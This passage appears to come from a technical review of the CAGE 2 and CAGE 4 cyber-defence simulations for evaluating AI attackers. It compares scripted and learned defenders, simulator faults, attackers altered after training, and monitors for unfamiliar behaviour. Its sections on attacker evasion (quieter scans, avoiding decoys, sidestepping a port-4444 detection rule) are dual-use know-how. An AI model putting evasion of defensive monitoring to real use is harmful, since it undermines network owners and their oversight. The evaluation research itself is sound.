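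Blue's responses are also slow. Analyse takes two turns and reports on files linked to recent alerts. Remove takes three turns and stops only the processes that monitoring has flagged. Blue can block traffic between zones in one turn, but it loses points if this stops users from working.

### How an attacker can make itself less visible

These are the choices that the two games leave to an attacker:

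| Choice | CAGE 2 | CAGE 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of scan | One type, which Blue always sees | Loud: one turn, 75% chance of an alert. Quiet: three turns, 25% |
| Number of machines to scan | Four on the shortest route | Each machine skipped avoids a possible alert and a possible decoy |
| Decoy check | Not available | Two turns; misses half of all decoys |
| Route | A few exploits go unseen, but only on machines with services other than SSH | Fewer alerts if it avoids machines with decoys |
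| When to escalate | An immediate escalation beats Remove | Escalation takes two turns, Remove three |
| Passing turns | Spreads the same alerts over more time | The same |
| Giving up a machine | Not available | Withdraw takes one turn and ends Red's access |
| Where to wait | User 0, which Blue cannot clear | The contractor network, which no agent defends |

Several of these tactics help only against particular defenders. Passing turns doesn't help against a script that reacts to each alert separately, but it could help against a defender that weighs several recent alerts together. Withdrawing from a machine makes sense if Blue is about to inspect it, but Red can predict that only if Blue follows a regular pattern.

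### How this compares with real detection

Real detection systems usually respond to something specific the attacker did. A rule in Vectra AI's *outbound_tcp_4444* flags connections from inside a company to port 4444 on an outside machine. Metasploit, a widely used attack toolkit, uses that port by default to control a machine after an exploit. An attacker who knows this can avoid the rule by using another port, but the connection may still trigger another rule or stand out because nobody in the company normally connects to that address.

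Security teams also combine evidence from different sources. In Contrast Security's *Example alert*, one sensor reports an attack on a web application. Another, on the machine itself, records the application starting a command line that downloads and runs a script from the internet. The system links the two records because they involve the same machine and occur within 30 minutes of each other. An attacker therefore has to avoid leaving a suspicious combination of traces, even when each step looks harmless by itself. In CAGE 4, a defender could learn to combine signals over time, but it gets only two signals per machine.

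Defenders sometimes search without any alert. *Key Service Statistics*, a sample report from the security company Rapid7, describes a hunt that began in February 2024, the day after Fortinet disclosed serious flaws in its remote-access devices. The hunters used firewall and login records to find customers with the affected devices, and warned them. The closest a defender in a gym can come to this is analysing a machine that has shown no sign of trouble. That can find an intruder, but a simulated defender can't learn of a new vulnerability from outside and search for it.

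Real defenders also have responses that CAGE lacks. For one kind of malware alert, Rapid7's *Suspicious Network Activity* recommends rebuilding the machine if necessary and having the user change their password. CAGE's Restore action corresponds to the rebuild, but nothing in CAGE corresponds to the password change, even though stolen credentials can let an intruder back into a clean machine. xaiqo's *Blue Team Action Catalogue* describes a gym in which the defender can isolate a machine or replace the credentials used by Kerberos, a common login system. Replacing them disrupts the business and costs 5,000 of the defender's 10,000 units of money, so the defender can afford it at most twice.

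Evasion in CAGE 2 mostly means acting before Blue can respond, and in CAGE 4 it also means choosing quieter scans and avoiding decoys. Neither game has an action for using a stolen password, disguising traffic as a normal user's or switching off a log. Knowing how to do these things doesn't lower an attacker's 25 per cent chance of triggering an alert with a quiet scan.

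## How strong the agents are, by competition scores and records of play

The CAGE 2 results rank defenders and also show how much damage the two active attackers do on networks ranging from undefended to defended by the winning entry. Kiely and colleagues received 18 entries and published results for 17, based on 1,000 episodes per pairing. The table gives mean scores for the 100-turn games. "Loss avoided" compares each score with the loss when nobody defends.

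| Defender | Against B-line | Loss avoided | Against Meander | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep (does nothing) | −1,134.0 | – | −972.4 | – |
| Random | −726.9 | 36% | −566.4 | 42% |
| Heuristic Restore | −184.3 | 84% | −192.6 | 80% |
| Organisers' PPO baseline | −30.2 | 97.3% | −22.2 | 97.7% |
| Apple's full-visibility defender (not an entry) | −14.9 | 98.7% | −15.2 | 98.4% |
| CardiffUni (first place) | −13.8 | 98.8% | −16.6 | 98.3% |
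| Apple's larger ensemble (second place) | −11.5 | 99.0% | −19.5 | 98.0% |

Wolk and colleagues took the figures in the first four rows from the organisers and those in the two Apple rows from their own runs. CardiffUni's scores are the midpoints of the organisers' 95 per cent intervals.

Restoring on alert takes no planning or training, yet it already avoids most of the loss to B-line:

(1134.03 − 184.34) / 1134.03 ≈ 84%

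Training a neural network raises this to 97 per cent, and the best entries reach about 99. Even Random avoids over a third of the loss, probably because nearly three quarters of its moves place decoys.

The undefended score also shows how little B-line needs in order to do well. Once B-line controls its whole route, Blue loses 13.1 points per turn: 10 for Impact, 3 for the servers and 0.1 for the user host. If every step on B-line's list worked the first time, Blue would lose about 1,141 points in 100 turns. The actual loss is 1,134, so failed actions delay B-line by only about half a turn per game. An AI attacker that did equally well on an undefended network would have shown only that it can carry out 15 steps in the right order.

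Heuristic Restore is a cruder defender than one would expect from its 84 per cent. Its six results against B-line and Meander add up to −658.39, but its total is −823.89. The other 165.5 points must come from its three games against the Sleep attacker, where a defender can lose points only by using Restore, at one point each time. Those games total 180 turns, so the script restored a machine on about 92 per cent of turns while nobody was attacking. The same subtraction for Random leaves 16.2 points, about what it should lose over 180 turns if it chooses with equal probability among 145 actions, 13 of which are Restores.

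At that rate, about half of the 184 points that Heuristic Restore loses to B-line are penalties for its own Restores. In 30-turn games against Meander, the script scores −44.29, which is worse than doing nothing (−39.31) or acting at random (−33.43). Meander barely reaches the operational server in that time, so the Restores have little damage to prevent.

### How much separates the best defenders

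All 17 entries avoided at least 93 per cent of the loss in the 100-turn games. Scores against the built-in attackers still separate weak learned defenders from strong ones. The worst entry lost nearly five times as many points as the best against B-line, and about four times as many against Meander. The choice of algorithm explains little of this gap, since three single-policy entries that all used PPO lost about 17, 30 and 54 points to B-line.

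CardiffUni won with a score of −54.57, and its lead of more than two points is too large to be explained by random variation. The order from second to fifth place is partly noise. Those four entries scored within about half a point of each other, and Wolk and colleagues give a 95 per cent interval of ±0.59 for the second-placed ensemble alone. In their own run, that ensemble scored −57.14, which would have put it behind the third-placed entry's −57.05.

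The intervals also leave out uncertainty from the seed, the number that determines a simulator's random draws. The organisers used one fixed seed. Wolk and colleagues found that the seed affects which exploits Red uses and therefore which decoys work, so a defender could benefit from decoys that happen to suit the official seed. Without a fixed seed, the scores of their defenders overlapped heavily, and running 5,000 episodes instead of 1,000 did not reduce the spread. This is expected, because more episodes make the mean more precise but leave single games as variable as before. The team had the impression that its defenders ranked in the same order across seeds.

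To test whether better information would help, Wolk and colleagues trained the full-visibility defender with no false alarms or missed intrusions and told it which attacker it faced. It scored −54.73 in total, almost exactly the same as CardiffUni, which worked with the normal alerts.

The full-visibility score is not an upper limit, so it doesn't show that CardiffUni plays almost perfectly. With ideal training, a defender with full visibility would do at least as well as one that sees less, because it could ignore the extra information. Yet both of Apple's ensembles beat the full-visibility defender against B-line at every game length. The team had trained that defender with mostly default settings, so it probably played worse than its information allowed.

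A better result was possible with ordinary alerts. A defender that recognised the attacker and then played like Apple's larger ensemble against B-line and like CardiffUni against Meander would score about −52. That is nearly three points better than the winner's score, but the gain is less than 0.1% of the 3,112 points an undefended network loses across all the pairings.

Perfect information did help against Meander, where the full-visibility defender beat CardiffUni by 1.4 points over 100 turns and the larger ensemble by 4.3. Wolk and colleagues attribute the difference to B-line's fixed path, which lets a defender anticipate its next move without seeing the last one. A good score against B-line may therefore reflect knowledge of its route more than skill at detecting intruders. An evaluator choosing a defender for a test of evasion needs one that is good at detection, which the CAGE 2 ranking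 hardly measures.

### CAGE 4 results

Kiely and colleagues designed CAGE 4 for teams of learned defenders, but hand-written ones did better. Rice and colleagues report that KEEP, the graph-based agent by King and colleagues, came fifth of 14 with a score of −193.68. King and colleagues say it was the best non-heuristic policy, which implies that the four defenders above it all used hand-written rules. The top two scored −113.81 and −118.46.

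A defender that does nothing in CAGE 4 scores −6,592.68, so KEEP avoids about 97 per cent of that loss and the winner about 98 per cent. Rice and colleagues estimate that the average of 100 KEEP games has a standard error of about 6.3 points. If the leading entries vary as much, the 4.65-point gap between first and second place is too small to tell which is better.

The teams that ranked above KEEP, four in all, released neither their code nor their trained agents. An evaluator who wants to test an AI attacker against a strong CAGE 4 defender therefore has to use KEEP or H-MARL Expert, a learned defender published after the challenge. Its creators report a score of −129.53, which would have placed it third. Rice and colleagues ran both defenders themselves and obtained −191.34 for KEEP and −131.34 for H-MARL Expert, close to the published figures.

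Two systems from 2026 also have better reported scores than KEEP, but Rice and colleagues found problems with the comparisons. ACDZero, which searches through possible moves before acting, has a reported score of −150.03, but its table lists KEEP's standard deviation as 21.07, about a third of what the audit measured. HC-MARL, a hierarchy of learned agents, has a reported score of −146.2, but its action counts include about 230 Restores per game. At the usual penalty of one point each, the Restores alone would put the score below −146.2. Either the score leaves out that penalty or the scored games involved far fewer Restores. Neither system's reported score would have reached the top three.

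The penalty for Restore also explains most of the difference in score between the two released defenders. In paired games, KEEP scored −187.32 and H-MARL Expert scored −136.43. KEEP used about 77 Restores per game and H-MARL Expert used 37. Without those penalties, the scores would be about −110 and −99, so the attacker does only slightly more damage to KEEP's network than to H-MARL Expert's.

Rice and colleagues also tested a version of perfect information in CAGE 4 by adding a rule to KEEP. The rule is given the true list of machines the attacker holds and restores them, and otherwise leaves the decisions to KEEP. This cut the damage by 31.4 points but added 36.9 points of Restore penalties. The combination scored 5.5 points worse than KEEP alone, with a 95 per cent interval that included zero. Against the standard attacker, a defender can therefore have much more information about the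 intrusion without scoring better. Such a rule had much more to recover against a more aggressive attacker.

### What the agents did turn by turn

A score doesn't show which moves produced it. In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) reran the CardiffUni and Mindrake defenders from CAGE 2 and recorded the true state of 12 machines before each of the defender's moves. They compared the states before and after a turn to see what an action changed. They could not always tell whose action had caused a change when both sides acted on the same machine in the same turn.

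The attackers wasted many of their moves. About 40 per cent of service scans targeted machines that Red had already scanned. Red already had root on the machines targeted by 40 to 45 per cent of privilege escalations and 10 to 15 per cent of exploits.

Part of this comes from the scripts' rules. When a decoy blocks B-line, it goes back and repeats exploits, escalations and scans it has already done. Between a fifth and a quarter of successful exploits give root immediately, but the script escalates anyway. An AI attacker could save many turns just by keeping an accurate list of the machines it controls, without being any better at evading the defender.

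The study contradicts Kiely and colleagues' view that the CardiffUni defender removed the attacker before it could escalate. Remove works only on a machine where Red has user-level access. About 56 per cent of CardiffUni's actions were Removes, but fewer than one Remove in 200, or 0.26 per cent of all its actions, targeted such a machine. CardiffUni seems to use Remove as a filler action because it carries no penalty. Mindrake uses decoys in the same way.

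Blue's most useful actions were decoys and Restores. According to Claypoole and colleagues, decoys blocked up to 94 per cent of the exploits that would have given Red root at once. Some of those attempts gave Red user-level access instead, which was still good for Blue because Red needed another turn to escalate, and Blue could restore the machine in that turn. Both defenders usually cleared an intrusion within one or two turns. In the second half of a typical game, Red repeatedly exploited a machine and Blue restored it.

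Claypoole and colleagues consider many of these Restores excessive, because 65 to 70 per cent of them were used on machines where Red had only user-level access. They argue that Remove would have worked equally well there without the penalty. This is doubtful against an attacker that escalates immediately, because only Restore overrides an escalation in the same turn, so the defenders had probably learned that Restore was worth the penalty.

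This style of defence depends on features of CAGE 2 that real networks lack. Claypoole and colleagues point out that organisations normally put decoys on separate machines, so that an attack on a decoy cannot affect a working system, and that decoys cost money to run and maintain. CAGE 2 lets Blue add them to its most important servers for free.

The number of mistakes a defender makes does not predict its score. Wolk and colleagues counted clearly unhelpful moves, such as removing malware from a clean machine or acting on one that Red could not reach. Their hierarchical agent made almost none, apart from an unnecessary Restore in roughly every second game. It still had the worst score of their six entries, −120.15, because it spent too many turns monitoring the network. The larger ensemble made several unhelpful moves per game and came second. A wasted turn does little harm when the built-in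 attackers are stuck behind a decoy.

For CAGE 4, Rice and colleagues checked whether KEEP was cleaning the right machines. The attacker was present 45.6 per cent of the times KEEP used Restore and 24.1 per cent of the times it used Remove. At any given time, the attacker held about 19 per cent of the machines that the defenders could restore. KEEP therefore chose machines much better than chance when it used Restore, but only slightly better when it used Remove.

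Unreliable alerts explain some of these errors. In supervised KEEP games, Rice and colleagues found that the attacker was present only 28.5 per cent of the time on machines that had raised an alert since Blue last cleaned them. Machines the attacker held had no outstanding alert nearly half the time, even though the standard attacker is as likely to scan loudly as quietly. An AI attacker that stays unflagged half the time in CAGE 4 has therefore matched a script that chooses between loud and quiet scans at random.

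### Faults that could change the rankings

Claypoole and colleagues reproduced the general pattern of the official CAGE 2 scores but not the exact numbers. In their runs, CardiffUni narrowly beat Mindrake in all six pairings with an active attacker. In the organisers' table, Mindrake's best entry, which placed third, lost fewer points to B-line over 100 turns than CardiffUni did (about 12.8 against 13.8), and the intervals do not overlap. A different seed or software version could explain the reversal.

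Emerson and colleagues found several faults in the CAGE 2 software that probably influenced what the defenders learned. They did not measure how the faults affected the rankings, so the right-hand column below is an inference from the rules of the game.

| Fault | How it could affect a ranking |
|---|---|
| The simulator identifies the Vsftpd decoy as Apache | If it also gives the decoy Apache's lower rank, attackers on User 3 and User 4 would choose real services instead. This hurts defenders that use many kinds of decoy. |
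| Nothing can remove a Femitter decoy | One turn of work protects a machine for the rest of the game. This helps defenders that rely on Femitter, as Apple's larger ensemble does against B-line. |
| Some machines resist exploits that should work on them | Red wastes turns there. This helps passive defenders and makes attackers look weaker. |
| Only certain exploits reliably trigger the penalty for a captured machine | Blue sometimes loses nothing while Red holds a machine but still pays to restore it. This helps defenders that seldom use Restore. |
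| Blue misses too many intrusions on certain machines | Defenders that wait for alerts respond late. This helps those that place decoys in advance. |

The competition was fair in that all the entrants used the same faulty software. But the winner's margin of about two points equals the penalty for two or three Restores across all nine pairings, and any of these faults could plausibly change a score by that much.

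The reward fault probably mattered little against B-line. The undefended loss differed by only seven points from the 1,141 calculated from B-line's list of steps. It would have been tens of points lower than that figure if the simulator had often failed to count the enterprise servers on B-line's route.

CAGE 4 has its own fault in handling actions that last several turns. Rice and colleagues found that if an agent gives a new order before its current action has finished, the simulator discards the order without an error message. If the discarded order was a Restore, the defenders still lose a point. KEEP and H-MARL Expert avoid this by checking whether their current action has finished.

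When Rice and colleagues switched off H-MARL Expert's check, its score fell from −136.43 to −282.41, although the simulator carried out the same actions as before in all 100 games. KEEP's score fell to −286.90 without its check. Switching off the checks narrowed the gap between the two defenders from about 51 points to less than five.

The same rule applies to attackers. The built-in attacker waits until its action has finished, but an AI attacker that gives an order every turn would lose any order given while an exploit was still running. It would receive no error message and might plan its next moves as if the lost orders had worked. Rice and colleagues infer this from the code and have not measured it, since nobody has released such an attacker. An evaluator could not spot the problem in CAGE 4's standard record, because it lists a discarded order as Sleep. The record also omits the true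 state of the machines, so an evaluator would have to record that too to repeat Claypoole and colleagues' kind of analysis.

### Why a score describes a pairing

In CAGE 2, the gap between two defenders depends on which attacker they face. Over 100 turns, CardiffUni does 2.3 points worse than Apple's larger ensemble against B-line but 2.9 points better against Meander. If every agent had a single level of strength, and a score were the defender's strength minus the attacker's, the gap would be the same against both attackers.

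CardiffUni's first place therefore depends on which attackers the organisers chose. It would fall to sixth if only the games against B-line counted. Meander accounts for more than half of CardiffUni's total loss, so results against it matter most.

The attackers' ranking also changes with the defender. B-line does more damage than Meander on an undefended network and against the organisers' PPO baseline, but Meander does more against Heuristic Restore, CardiffUni and Apple's larger ensemble. An evaluator who tested both attackers against only one of these defenders could rank either one first.

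*Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* reports that the Mindrake team's winning defender in CAGE 1 lost 8.09 points to B-line and 4.58 to Meander over 100 turns. In CAGE 2, the team's best entry lost about 12.8 points to B-line and 17.7 to Meander, so Meander went from the easier opponent to the harder one. The defender, its available actions and the software all differed between the two challenges, so it isn't possible to tell from the scores alone which change caused the larger losses or the reversal.

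The same defender can produce very different scores. KEEP normally samples its actions from the probabilities its network assigns. When Rice and colleagues made it always choose the most probable action, its score fell from −187.32 to −552.22. They also retrained KEEP three times with a repaired version of its published training code, and the three copies scored between −316.72 and −189.97. Evaluators therefore have to report which trained copy of a defender they used and how it selected its actions.

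Averages can also hide the games in which the attacker succeeds, which matter most when testing an attacker. The Mindrake team concluded from its CAGE 1 scores that, on average, the operational server was never compromised. But an average loss of about 8 points could also mean that the attacker disrupted the server for eight turns in one game out of ten, which would be a 10 per cent success rate in a dangerous-capability evaluation.

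A defender can lose points without any action by the attacker. Heuristic Restore loses about 92 points per 100 turns to an attacker that does nothing, half of what it loses to B-line. It loses these points by reacting to false alarms, so a test that scores an AI attacker by the defender's losses would credit the attacker with them.

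## What happens when the attacker changes after training

Entrants in CAGE 2 could train their defenders against the same attackers used to score them. When an AI attacker is being evaluated, however, the defender has never trained against it. Several research groups have recreated part of this situation by training a defender against the standard scripted attackers and then changing the attacker. Their experiments test the defender, but they also matter for testing attackers, because an evaluator who reuses a trained defender needs to know how well it still defends against an unfamiliar opponent.

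### Training on one attacker and testing on both

The simplest version of the experiment needs no new attacker. In CAGE 1, the Mindrake team trained one policy only against B-line and another only against Meander, then ran each of them against both. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* gives the mean scores:

| Defender | Against B-line | Against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| B-line specialist | −10.80 | −61.05 |
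| Meander specialist | −38.52 | −7.06 |
| Learned selector | −11.01 | −5.84 |
| Selector that knows the attacker | −10.7 | −6.12 |
| Random choice of specialist | −41.68 | −33.52 |

The B-line specialist loses almost nine times as many points against Meander as the Meander specialist does. Against B-line, the Meander specialist loses about 3.6 times as many points as the B-line specialist. This difference is expected, because Meander sooner or later attacks every machine on B-line's route, so a defender trained against Meander has at least encountered attacks there. A defender trained against B-line has never encountered an attack on most of the machines that Meander takes.

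The team's learned selector, which chooses between the specialists on every turn, does about as well as a version that is always given the attacker's identity. But it only has to distinguish two attackers, and it was trained against both.

Nyberg and Johnson (2024), in *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks*, argue that researchers should not assume a defender can train against every kind of attacker. They trained only against Meander in CAGE 2 and kept B-line for the test. Their conventional defenders, each trained for one of seven versions of the network, averaged a total score of −78 over both attackers and all three game lengths, compared with −2,104 for untrained defenders. Practice against Meander therefore carried over to B-line to a useful degree, as it did for the Mindrake team. The paper doesn't report the B-line games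 separately, so the size of the remaining gap in the defenders' performance is unclear.

King and colleagues ran the same kind of test with their graph-based defenders. The defenders did about as well against the attacker missing from their training as Apple's hierarchical agent, the weakest of Apple's six CAGE 2 entries. The defender trained only on Meander also did slightly worse against Meander than a defender trained on both attackers.

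### An attacker that skips half its turns

King and colleagues then made two new attackers, Sleepy-Meander and Sleepy-B-line. On each turn, these have a 50 per cent chance of doing nothing and otherwise make the move the original script would have made. King and colleagues compare this to a defender that has trained against automated attacks and then meets a slower, human attacker.

A slower attacker ought to be easier to stop, yet CardiffUni's winning defender did far worse. In the worst case its score deteriorated by 1,982 per cent. If that figure refers to the 100-turn game against Meander, where CardiffUni normally loses 16.60 points, the loss was

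16.60 × (1 + 19.82) ≈ 346 points

That is more than a third of what an undefended network loses to Meander at full speed.

The cause is CardiffUni's selector, which must assign every attacker to one of its two specialists. According to Nyberg and Johnson, the selector uses hard-coded rules, and it assigned Sleepy-Meander to the B-line specialist. If those rules rely on the first three turns, by which point the two scripts have diverged, pauses will often disrupt them, because Sleepy-Meander acts on all three turns in only one game out of eight (0.5³).

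The graph-based defender in the same experiment did not have this problem. Its loss against Sleepy-B-line fell by half, in line with the attacker's lower speed, and its loss against Sleepy-Meander stayed about the same or fell slightly. King and colleagues credit the graph representation. But their defender also uses a single policy, trained against B-line or Meander at random in each game, whereas CardiffUni's uses a selector that can pick the wrong specialist. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations, though testing a conventional single-policy defender against the sleepy attackers would have helped.

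Sleepy-Meander has no ability that Meander lacks, and it does not take the defender into account. An AI attacker that happened to wait early in the game could get the same result against CardiffUni's defender, and to an evaluator its score would look like a major win over the CAGE 2 champion.

### An attacker that goes back to machines it has lost

Wolk and colleagues changed how the attacker chooses targets, not when it acts. Their new attacker, RandomMeander, ignores Meander's list of already exploited machines and attacks a known machine at random, even if it already controls that machine. The table shows mean scores over 1,000 games of 100 turns.

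| Defender | Against Meander | Against RandomMeander | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | −972.43 | −794.0 | −18% |
| Random | −566.41 | −428.16 | −24% |
| Heuristic Restore | −192.62 | −175.22 | −9% |
| Apple's larger ensemble | −19.45 | −26.83 | +38% |
| Apple's smaller ensemble | −19.81 | −26.34 | +33% |
| Transfer learning | −18.24 | −24.68 | +35% |
| Transfer learning with embedding | −24.31 | −26.95 | +11% |
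| Tuned PPO | −22.82 | −37.54 | +65% |
| Hierarchical PPO | −57.89 | −42.08 | −27% |

Apple trained each transfer-learning defender as a single policy on a sequence of attackers and game lengths. Tuned PPO is also a single policy, trained on an even mix of the B-line and Meander attackers.

RandomMeander is a weaker attacker than Meander on an undefended network because it wastes turns on machines it already holds. It scores 178 fewer points there, which corresponds to about 12 turns of full control. All three untrained defenders lose less to RandomMeander than to Meander, but five of the six trained defenders lose more.

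Wolk and colleagues suggest that RandomMeander follows paths their defenders had never seen, because it tries to retake machines that Blue has cleaned. But retaking lost machines is also an advantage against any defender that evicts intruders, so some of the extra damage could come from a better tactic rather than from surprise. The tactic doesn't help on an undefended network, where Red never loses a machine. Heuristic Restore evicts constantly and still lost less to RandomMeander, which is some evidence for surprise. Training a defender against RandomMeander and comparing the scores would separate the two explanations, but Wolk and colleagues didn't report such a test.

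The percentages also exaggerate the drop in performance. Apple's larger ensemble lost about seven more points per game, and all six trained defenders still prevented roughly 95 to 97 per cent of the damage RandomMeander does to an undefended network. None of them collapsed the way CardiffUni's defender did against Sleepy-Meander, probably because they don't depend on identifying their opponent.

The defenders' ranking changed more than their overall level of performance. The two ensembles and the two transfer-learning defenders were spread over about six points against Meander but finished within 2.3 points of each other against RandomMeander, so much of the difference between them came from how well each one fitted Meander. The hierarchical agent improved but was still the worst of the six. Wolk and colleagues suggest that it perhaps improved because it was less closely optimised against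 each attacker's habits.

A trained defender's performance seems to depend more on how predictable the attacker is than on how efficient it is. B-line does the most damage to an undefended network and RandomMeander the least, but Apple's defenders mostly did best against B-line and worst against RandomMeander. Wolk and colleagues add that an untested strategy may do even more damage to their defenders.

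### An attacker that changes its plan during the game

A selector that decides only once, at the start, is vulnerable to an attacker that changes later. *Designing Robust Cyber-Defense Agents with Evolving Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker called RedSwitch, built to exploit this weakness. RedSwitch starts as Meander and becomes B-line after a random number of turns. The switch is meant to mimic a real intruder, who may explore a network first and attack more directly after learning its layout.

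One defender uses a behaviour tree, a structure of conditions and actions that the program works through from the top on every turn. One condition checks whether the current defence strategy still suits the attacker. If it doesn't, the tree switches to another learned policy before choosing a move. In CAGE 2, this defender's average reward was 39 per cent better than that of a state-of-the-art method. The defender had already encountered both of the attackers that RedSwitch combines, so the result shows that it can follow a change between two known opponents.

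Even that kind of change can put a defender in situations it didn't encounter in training. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos (2024) added a monitor to the same defender. They recorded 10,000 games against each script and noted which observation followed each combination of observation and defensive action. During a later game, the monitor raises an alarm if a transition occurs that never appeared in the recordings.

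New transitions were rare against the unaltered scripts. They appeared in 15 of 1,000 games against Meander and in one of 1,000 games against B-line. B-line is close to a fixed part of the environment, since it produced one new transition in 100,000 turns.

When RedSwitch changed from Meander to B-line, the monitor raised an alarm on the next turn. The defender could not return the game to normal just by switching to its B-line policy, because Meander had left the network in a condition that B-line never produces. It first had to restore the affected machine. New transitions kept occurring if it skipped this step, but otherwise there were between zero and two per game. In another run, the researchers removed everything the defender had learned about B-line. The monitor still detected the change at once, but the number of new transitions per game rose sharply.

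This kind of alarm detects unfamiliar situations, which are not the same as dangerous ones. When the researchers tightened the rule to flag any transition with a probability below one in 100,000, it flagged all 1,000 Meander games and 782 of the B-line games.

### Working out the attacker's moves from the alerts

Researchers have also measured predictability directly. Samaddar, Neema and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, trained neural networks to infer the attacker's last action in CAGE 2 from what the defender can see. The method has three stages:

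1. One network receives two consecutive observations and the defender's action between them, and compresses them into a short code for whatever the attacker did. A second network has to reconstruct the later observation from the earlier one, the defender's action and this code. The code is useful only if it captures the effect of the hidden move.
2. Another network learns to produce the same codes from the observations and the defender's action.
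3. A final network translates each code into a named action, a target machine and a subnet.

The training data came from only 100 games against each script. The researchers then tested the networks against B-line and Meander, and against RedSwitch without further training.

| Attacker | Correct to the machine | Correct to the subnet |
|---|---|---|
| B-line | 95.28% | 99.82% |
| Meander | 77.71% | 97.49% |
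| RedSwitch | 83.83% | 95.85% |

These figures measure how well the defender can infer the move just made. They don't directly measure how well it could forecast the next one, although B-line's next move is easy to predict from its last. In 100 games against B-line, four moves made up about 92 per cent of those the system inferred on turns when an intruder had root access somewhere: exploit User 3, escalate there, scan Enterprise host 0 and exploit Enterprise host 0. B-line's rules make it loop through these moves when it can't get past the enterprise host.

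Samaddar and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy for Meander to randomness in its choice of targets. The developer guide describes no random choices in Meander's rules, so the number of machines it works on at once may matter more. At machine level, accuracy for RedSwitch falls between that for the two scripts, as expected for a mixture of them. At subnet level it is lower than for either script, which suggests that the switch itself reduces accuracy somewhat.

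Training the method's third stage requires labels of the attacker's actual actions, and the researchers had to modify the simulator to get them. No such labels exist for an attacker that has not yet appeared. When the defender has no learned model for its opponent, it just records the observations for later analysis.

### Changing the network instead

A defender can cope with a new attacker and still fail on a new network. King and colleagues' defender that handled the sleepy attackers still read the machines in a fixed order. When the researchers shuffled that order, its total score dropped to −1,950.72, about the same as acting at random. The scores of their fully graph-based versions changed by less than 2 per cent. When Wolk and colleagues swapped the names and operating systems of a few machines, their ensembles lost 150 to 213 per cent more points. The same ensembles lost only about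 25 per cent more when the attacker had new routes. Dudman's *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) and *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025) also present defenders designed for changing networks, but the second uses only Meander as its attacker. Attackers can also fail on a changed network. In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026), attackers trained on five sets of network addresses could do much worse on a sixth, although nothing else had changed.

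### How different the new attackers really are

RandomMeander removes one restriction from Meander. The sleepy attackers add a coin toss to the existing scripts, and RedSwitch plays one script after the other. The "random" attacker used by Hammar and colleagues is B-line in half of the games and Meander in the other half. Like the original scripts, all these attackers ignore the defender and don't try to hide.

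A defender that scores well against two scripted attackers may still lack general skill, and small edits to the scripts are enough to show this. The size of an edit doesn't reliably predict its effect. Depending on the defender, a minor change to Meander cut the loss by a quarter, raised it by a third or multiplied it many times. The number of scripts in a test is therefore a poor measure of their variety. B-line and Meander differ enough that each defeats defenders trained only against the other, but a single defender can learn to counter both almost completely.

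The experiments can't show how these defenders would do against an attacker with different aims, new techniques or a plan that depends on what the defender does. A defender like CardiffUni's would probably do worse the more the attacker changed. But an unfamiliar attacker can also be incompetent, and most defenders would presumably have little trouble with an AI system that wanders around the network without a plan, however unusual its moves.

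### Better designs and more varied training

Some evidence supports the view that these failures are specific to particular defenders and that better engineering will remove them. The Mindrake team's selector reconsidered its choice every turn, the behaviour tree kept track of RedSwitch when its plan changed, and King and colleagues' single policy took advantage of slower attackers instead of mistaking them for something else.

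Varying the attacker during training has a weaker record. Wolk and colleagues trained their defenders on different mixtures of B-line and Meander to keep them from overfitting to one attacker. Tuned PPO, which trained on an even mix, deteriorated the most against RandomMeander. King and colleagues also used an even mix and got good results, but they tested against the sleepy attackers, which visit the same machines in the same way as the originals. Neither team tested its defenders against the other's new attackers, so it is hard to say whose approach is more robust.

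The case for graph-based designs is also stronger when the network changes than when the attacker does. Nyberg and Johnson point out that a new attacker changes how the whole problem behaves, and that representing the network as a graph doesn't directly address this. A graph-based defender might learn rules general enough to work against any attacker, but so might a conventional defender.

*Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) proposes a more ambitious method, which generates new attackers by learning how an attacker could use newly added actions, then adapts the defender to them. The edits above, by contrast, only rearrange what the attacker could already do. The method still depends on someone adding the new actions to the simulator before a real attacker uses them.

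Most defenders also haven't been tested hard enough to support claims of robustness. Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) observe in *Trident* that researchers still evaluate learned defenders almost exclusively against fixed scripts, and that attackers optimised against a particular defender do far more damage.

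## Opponents that learn, and the search for the strongest reply

Unlike a script, a learned attacker can practise against a particular defender until it finds that defender's weaknesses. Researchers mostly use learned attackers to test defenders, because they want to know the worst an attacker could do. Someone testing an AI attacker can use the same methods to train tougher defenders, or to measure how much damage a well-practised attacker does and compare the AI system's results with that damage.

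Learned attackers are still uncommon. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation, and Response Systems* (2026) cites a survey of more than 160 papers on AI agents in security. Only eight used reinforcement learning or learning from preferences, and most existing work deals with defence.

### Training an attacker against one defender

The simplest method is to freeze a defender and train an attacker against it. A frozen defender behaves like part of the network, so ordinary algorithms such as PPO work without changes. MiniCAGE allows this for CAGE 2, but under slightly different rules. According to Emerson and colleagues, its defender has one decoy action per machine, which places the strongest decoy by default. Attackers trained in MiniCAGE therefore face better decoys than some defenders would choose in CAGE 2.

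The reward determines what kind of attacker training produces. Miles's poster *AI vs. AI*, from the British consultancy Frazer-Nash, describes attackers trained in a simulator owned by the telecoms company BT. The researchers developed several strategies with BT's offensive security team and expressed them as reward functions. One rewards the fastest route to a target, another the stealthiest route, and another staying in the network unnoticed. Attackers trained for the fastest route could find and take over their target in networks of ten nodes. An attacker trained on CAGE 2's own reward, which ignores detection, learns to avoid alerts only if the defender's response to them lowers its score.

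The weakness of training against a fixed opponent is overfitting. In *Competitive Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, a 2023 thesis from the Royal Military College of Canada, McDonald points out that such an opponent rarely plays optimally, so the agent will almost certainly come to rely on its mistakes.

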